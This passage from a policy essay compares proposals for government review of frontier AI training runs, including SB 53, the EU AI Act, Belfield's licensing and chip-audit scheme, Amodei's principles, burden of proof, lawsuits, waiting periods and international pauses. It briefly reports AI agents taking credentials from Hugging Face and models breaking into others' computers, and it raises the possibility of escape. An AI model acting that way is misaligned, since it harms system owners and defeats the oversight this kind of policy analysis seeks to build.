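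Supervisors with access to a company also need to be willing to act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that they had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly.

### What the law requires before training

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its main duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

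The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Companies can show they comply by signing its voluntary Code of Practice.

| Stage | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Publish a general safety framework and follow it | Notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, then adopt a safety framework within four weeks |
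| Training and internal use | Send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, and report critical incidents | Assess the model at chosen points, and continue development only if the company finds the risks acceptable |
| Release | Publish a report on the model, including its risk assessments, by the day of release | Send the EU's AI Office a detailed safety report on the model |
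| After a breach | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and possible withdrawal of the model from the market |

Neither the Code nor SB 53 requires a company to get approval for a run. The Code comes closest because its signatories promise to stop development if the risks are unacceptable, but each company judges that for itself. SB 53's framework describes a company's general practices rather than a particular run. A developer could follow both sets of rules and start the imagined RL run before any official had read its safety case.

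The European notice is still useful because companies plan their compute well in advance. Regulators may therefore hear about a model before its training starts and ask questions while the answers might still change the plan.

American law could also become weaker. *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, summarises a White House proposal that would create no new regulatory bodies and override state AI laws. Amodei argues that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. OpenAI also wants mandatory national rules, and until Congress passes them it supports state laws, including a California bill to designate independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks,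 according to Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

### From notice to permission

The most direct proposal for approving training runs is in Belfield (2024), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, posted online in July 2025. It would first require companies to tell the government about planned frontier runs. As risks grew, a company would also have to submit a structured case that the run was acceptably safe, covering the model's expected capabilities, its security and the plans for testing it. Independent assessors could comment on the case.

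Each run might eventually need a regulator's approval, as rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments already do. If the company could not convince the regulator that the risk was low enough, the run should not go ahead.

Belfield would enforce oversight through AI chips. A company that refused oversight would not be allowed to accumulate the number of chips that a frontier run needs. Data centres would report how their chips were used, and auditors might send a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for an undeclared run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use without seeing what it was computing.

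The scheme's weak point is its trigger. Belfield assumes that capability will keep growing mainly through compute, and says the scheme would be much less well motivated if better algorithms changed this. Anthropic's disclosures about its training compute showed that better algorithms had changed this by December 2026.

Two years after Belfield wrote the paper, some of the companies it would regulate were asking for parts of it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation:

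1. risk assessments whenever a company begins training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as at release;
2. testing by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block both releases and internal training;
3. embedded evaluators;
4. a waiting period before a much more capable model can help improve the next one;
5. capability thresholds that block training or deployment unless safety and security have improved to match.

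On the same day, OpenAI published its own call for shared thresholds, with "evolving limits" on how far AI may surpass people. The proposal does not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes mandatory government testing before release, which is too late to prevent harm during training. But it also proposes graduated limits on autonomous AI research, and legal authority, set up in advance, to impose stricter measures if other capabilities become too dangerous. Those measures could start with demands for more information or testing and go as far as restricting access to computing power. For high-consequence systems, it proposes a safety brake controlled by someone outside the system.

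*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* starts with a common hazard scale. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and several security and health agencies would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would require its own safeguards, as the levels for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories do now. The agencies would test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months. A common scale would stop each company from defining danger for itself, but officials would still have to assign a model a level before it was trained.

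### Who has to prove what

Anthropic had earlier circulated a much weaker bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. The draft would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not have needed a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

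| Proposal | What triggers a review | Who must prove what | What the reviewer may see | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's final stage | A planned run above a compute threshold | The developer shows that the run is acceptably safe | Forecasts, security details and testing plans | The run does not start |
| Amodei's principles | The start of training, internal use or release | The developer shows that safety has kept up with capability | Roughly what an employee can see | Testers block the training or the release |
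| OpenAI's thresholds | A model reaching a shared limit | The developer shows that its safeguards are sufficient | Left open | Left open |
| Microsoft's framework | The coming release of a frontier-defining model | The model must undergo government tests | Company, independent and government test results | Stronger safeguards or limits on deployment, and restricted computing power if necessary |
| Hazard scale | The model's hazard level | The developer has the safeguards its level requires | All facilities and models | Examiners address the risk, with penalties for hiding risks in some defence work |
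| Anthropic's leaked bill | The government's belief that a model is dangerous | The government shows an imminent catastrophic risk | Whatever the parties can put before a court | The court blocks the model |

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear, and before a run it usually is. Suppose reviewers look at 100 planned runs. Ten are clearly safe, five are clearly dangerous, and nobody can tell about the other 85. If the developer has to prove safety, 90 runs stop. If the government has to prove danger, only five stop, because the 85 unclear runs go ahead.

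The imagined RL run has an estimated risk of one in 50,000, so a developer that had to prove the risk was below one in ten million would fail. If the government instead had to prove that catastrophe was imminent, it would fail too, and the run would go ahead. OpenAI tightened its controls in August because it could not rule out that Astra had reached a critical level of hacking ability. A court applying the leaked bill could not have ordered a halt on the basis of that uncertainty.

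"Imminent" is an especially poor test for a training run, because by the time a government could prove that a catastrophe was close, the model might already have escaped. OpenAI, for example, took eight days to notice that its agents had taken credentials from Hugging Face.

A judge offers some protection that a regulator may not. The company gets a hearing, the government has to explain itself, and a politician cannot easily shut down a developer they dislike. A law could keep much of this protection by letting a regulator order a short halt on limited evidence but requiring it to persuade a court before extending the halt. A mistaken order could delay the imagined run by a few weeks, but the run could then resume from a checkpoint.

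### Collider suits and the case against AI developers

People have previously asked courts to stop experiments they considered dangerous. In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to halt American participation in the Large Hadron Collider until a further safety review. The judge dismissed the case that September because the United States had too small a role in the project for American environmental law to apply. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010 on the grounds that Wagner had shown no credible threat of harm and that an order against the American government would not have stopped CERN, which runs the collider.

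Germany's constitutional court rejected a similar complaint in 2010. It held that the size of the alleged disaster did not excuse the complainant from explaining how the collider could cause it. The rule is sensible because otherwise anyone could stop any experiment by imagining a large enough catastrophe. But it puts the burden of explanation on people who usually know less than the experimenters.

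On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit quotes company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

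Its position is stronger than Wagner's because the defendants do business in California, so an order could bind them, and because their models have already broken into other people's computers. But those incidents caused little lasting damage, and the plaintiffs still have to connect them to a much larger harm. Private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law must also show that they have lost money or property, which is difficult when the catastrophe has not happened.

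A court can force a company to hand over documents and its staff to testify under oath, which may reveal more than a voluntary audit. But lawsuits are slow. The appeal over the collider ended more than two years after Wagner sued, while a frontier RL run can finish in six weeks. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner, but normally only if the plaintiffs first show that they are likely to win.

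Courts can also punish harm afterwards. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that companies should remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they obeyed every AI regulation. The threat of damages may make companies more careful about ordinary accidents. It works less well for irreversible harm, because a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

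### Whether pacing by safety cases acts too late

Westover objects to the idea behind most of these proposals, that companies should slow down only when they cannot make a convincing safety case. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The brakes may work more slowly than expected, even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is.

To separate this problem from poor testing, Westover imagines a magic box that always correctly predicts whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. A company with the box could still develop dangerous methods and have them stolen. Rivals would also find it hard to believe a promise to stop at some unspecified future date. Slowing down now would be more convincing because it costs the company money. The rule could also discourage companies from running tests in which a model might misbehave.

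Real reviewers have no such box, so Westover expects them to rely on loose judgement while companies press them to approve runs. They would then probably grant approval without proper scrutiny.

Reviewing a run before training starts addresses part of this, but a company might still pass ten reviews in a row while its runs get steadily closer to causing irreversible harm.

The answer to the rubber-stamping objection depends on the burden of proof. If nobody can make a convincing case for a dangerous model, a strict reviewer will refuse every such case, and development will slow down. Westover is therefore predicting that reviewers will be lenient, which is reasonable given how readily NASA granted the Ranger waivers. A reviewer who gains nothing from the run would probably do better, though the politicians the reviewer answers to may want it to go ahead.

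Westover prefers fixed rules that need less judgement. One option would forbid companies to use models made in the last six months for AI research. A second would forbid using models made after January 2026, and a third would cap the compute spent on AI research. Westover would use the time gained to develop a better science of risk assessment.

Amodei's waiting period uses the same mechanism with a shorter delay. If *H* is the newest model's time horizon, *w* is the wait and *d* is the doubling time, the best model available for capability research has a horizon of about:

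*H* × 2<sup>−*w*/*d*</sup>

The table below starts from METR's figures of 27 hours for the newest model and 3.6 months for the doubling time.

| Waiting period | Horizon of the best model available for research |
|---|---|
| None | 27 hours |
| 14 days, adopted by Anthropic | About 25 hours |
| 60 to 90 days, proposed by Amodei for a law | About 15 to 18 hours |
| Six months, proposed by Westover | About 8.5 hours |

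By this measure, Anthropic's rule barely changes the tools its researchers can use. Häggström (2026) similarly complains in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that if Anthropic were six model generations away from losing control, six waits of 14 days would gain only 84 days. Anthropic has said it may lengthen the wait.

Waiting periods are easy to check but crude. They apply equally to well-contained and badly contained models, and a company could obey them while training a dangerous model with older tools. A competent reviewer can use a safety case to tell these situations apart. Waiting periods and safety cases protect against different mistakes, so a regulator could reasonably require both.

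### Delay and favouritism

Anyone with the power to refuse a training run could refuse a beneficial one. Amodei's September essay gives a personal reason to care about this: Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research, people could die because of a delay of several months, and they would be harder to identify than the victims of an accident. Westover also accepts that using safety cases to pace development might pause it for too long.

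The length of the delay depends partly on when the review starts. If a regulator takes 90 days to review each case, a company that trains two frontier models a year and stops work during each review loses about half the year. But companies spend a long time planning a run, and Belfield expects risk assessment to be part of that planning already. A regulator that read the case during this period might delay the start by only a few weeks. Late changes to the run would still need a quick answer, as Curiosity's drill did.

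Favouritism may be harder to prevent. Safety cases are long and involve many judgements, so a regulator could approve one company's case and reject a similar one from a company it disliked. Westover raises this risk for auditors as well as officials. A large company might also help write standards that suit its own methods. Microsoft wants governments to build on existing industry practice. This makes sense because industry has most of the expertise, but it gives established companies an advantage.

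A regulator could publish its standards beforehand and give written reasons for each decision, with secret technical details removed. Outsiders could then see whether it treated similar cases the same way. A compute threshold is a number, so it leaves the regulator less room for favouritism, but it is also the least accurate guide to danger. A narrow scope would exempt most developers. OpenAI, for instance, says frontier safety rules should cover only the few well-resourced laboratories building the most capable systems.

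### Rivals who do not stop

The competitive objection to prior approval is that stopping a careful developer may only let a less careful one take the lead. Amodei gives this as a reason to reject a general pause, along with AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that they couldn't. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

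Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, replies that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whatever its rivals do. Other writers have argued over a more specific plan, "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). The blogger Scott Alexander opposed it, and Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin criticised Alexander's reasoning. One company's stop would gain little time if rivals carried on unchanged, but it could gain a great deal if it persuaded governments to act.

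If an American company paused, some of its followers would also slow down, because it would publish fewer results and release fewer models for them to learn from. Westover notes that much of China's AI progress builds on American progress, so the American lead is larger than it looks. This dependence weakens the competitive objection to pausing, but a determined rival could still do the research itself.

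Companies could agree to stop together. OpenAI called for shared limits partly so that cautious developers would not fall behind, and says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". But a private agreement between competitors to slow their products may break antitrust law, and each company would be tempted to cheat. A statute could remove the antitrust problem and provide inspectors to detect cheating, but only within one country.

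*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, estimates how long others would take to catch up under a narrower or wider pause. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up.

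Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a worldwide agreement led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, one hundredth of California's threshold, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. No frontier run could be approved, however good its safety case. Inspectors would monitor any site with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and governments would restrict research into better algorithms.

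This agreement answers the competitive objection better than a national rule does, but it has much greater drawbacks. The paper acknowledges that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors, and that the political will for it does not exist. Belfield's milder international scheme would let countries continue frontier training if an international agency certified their regulations, and would bar uncertified countries from importing advanced chips. It would work only while a few countries controlled the chip supply.

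In September 2026 the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline would let each government warn the other that something had gone wrong, but it would not give either a say over the other's training runs.
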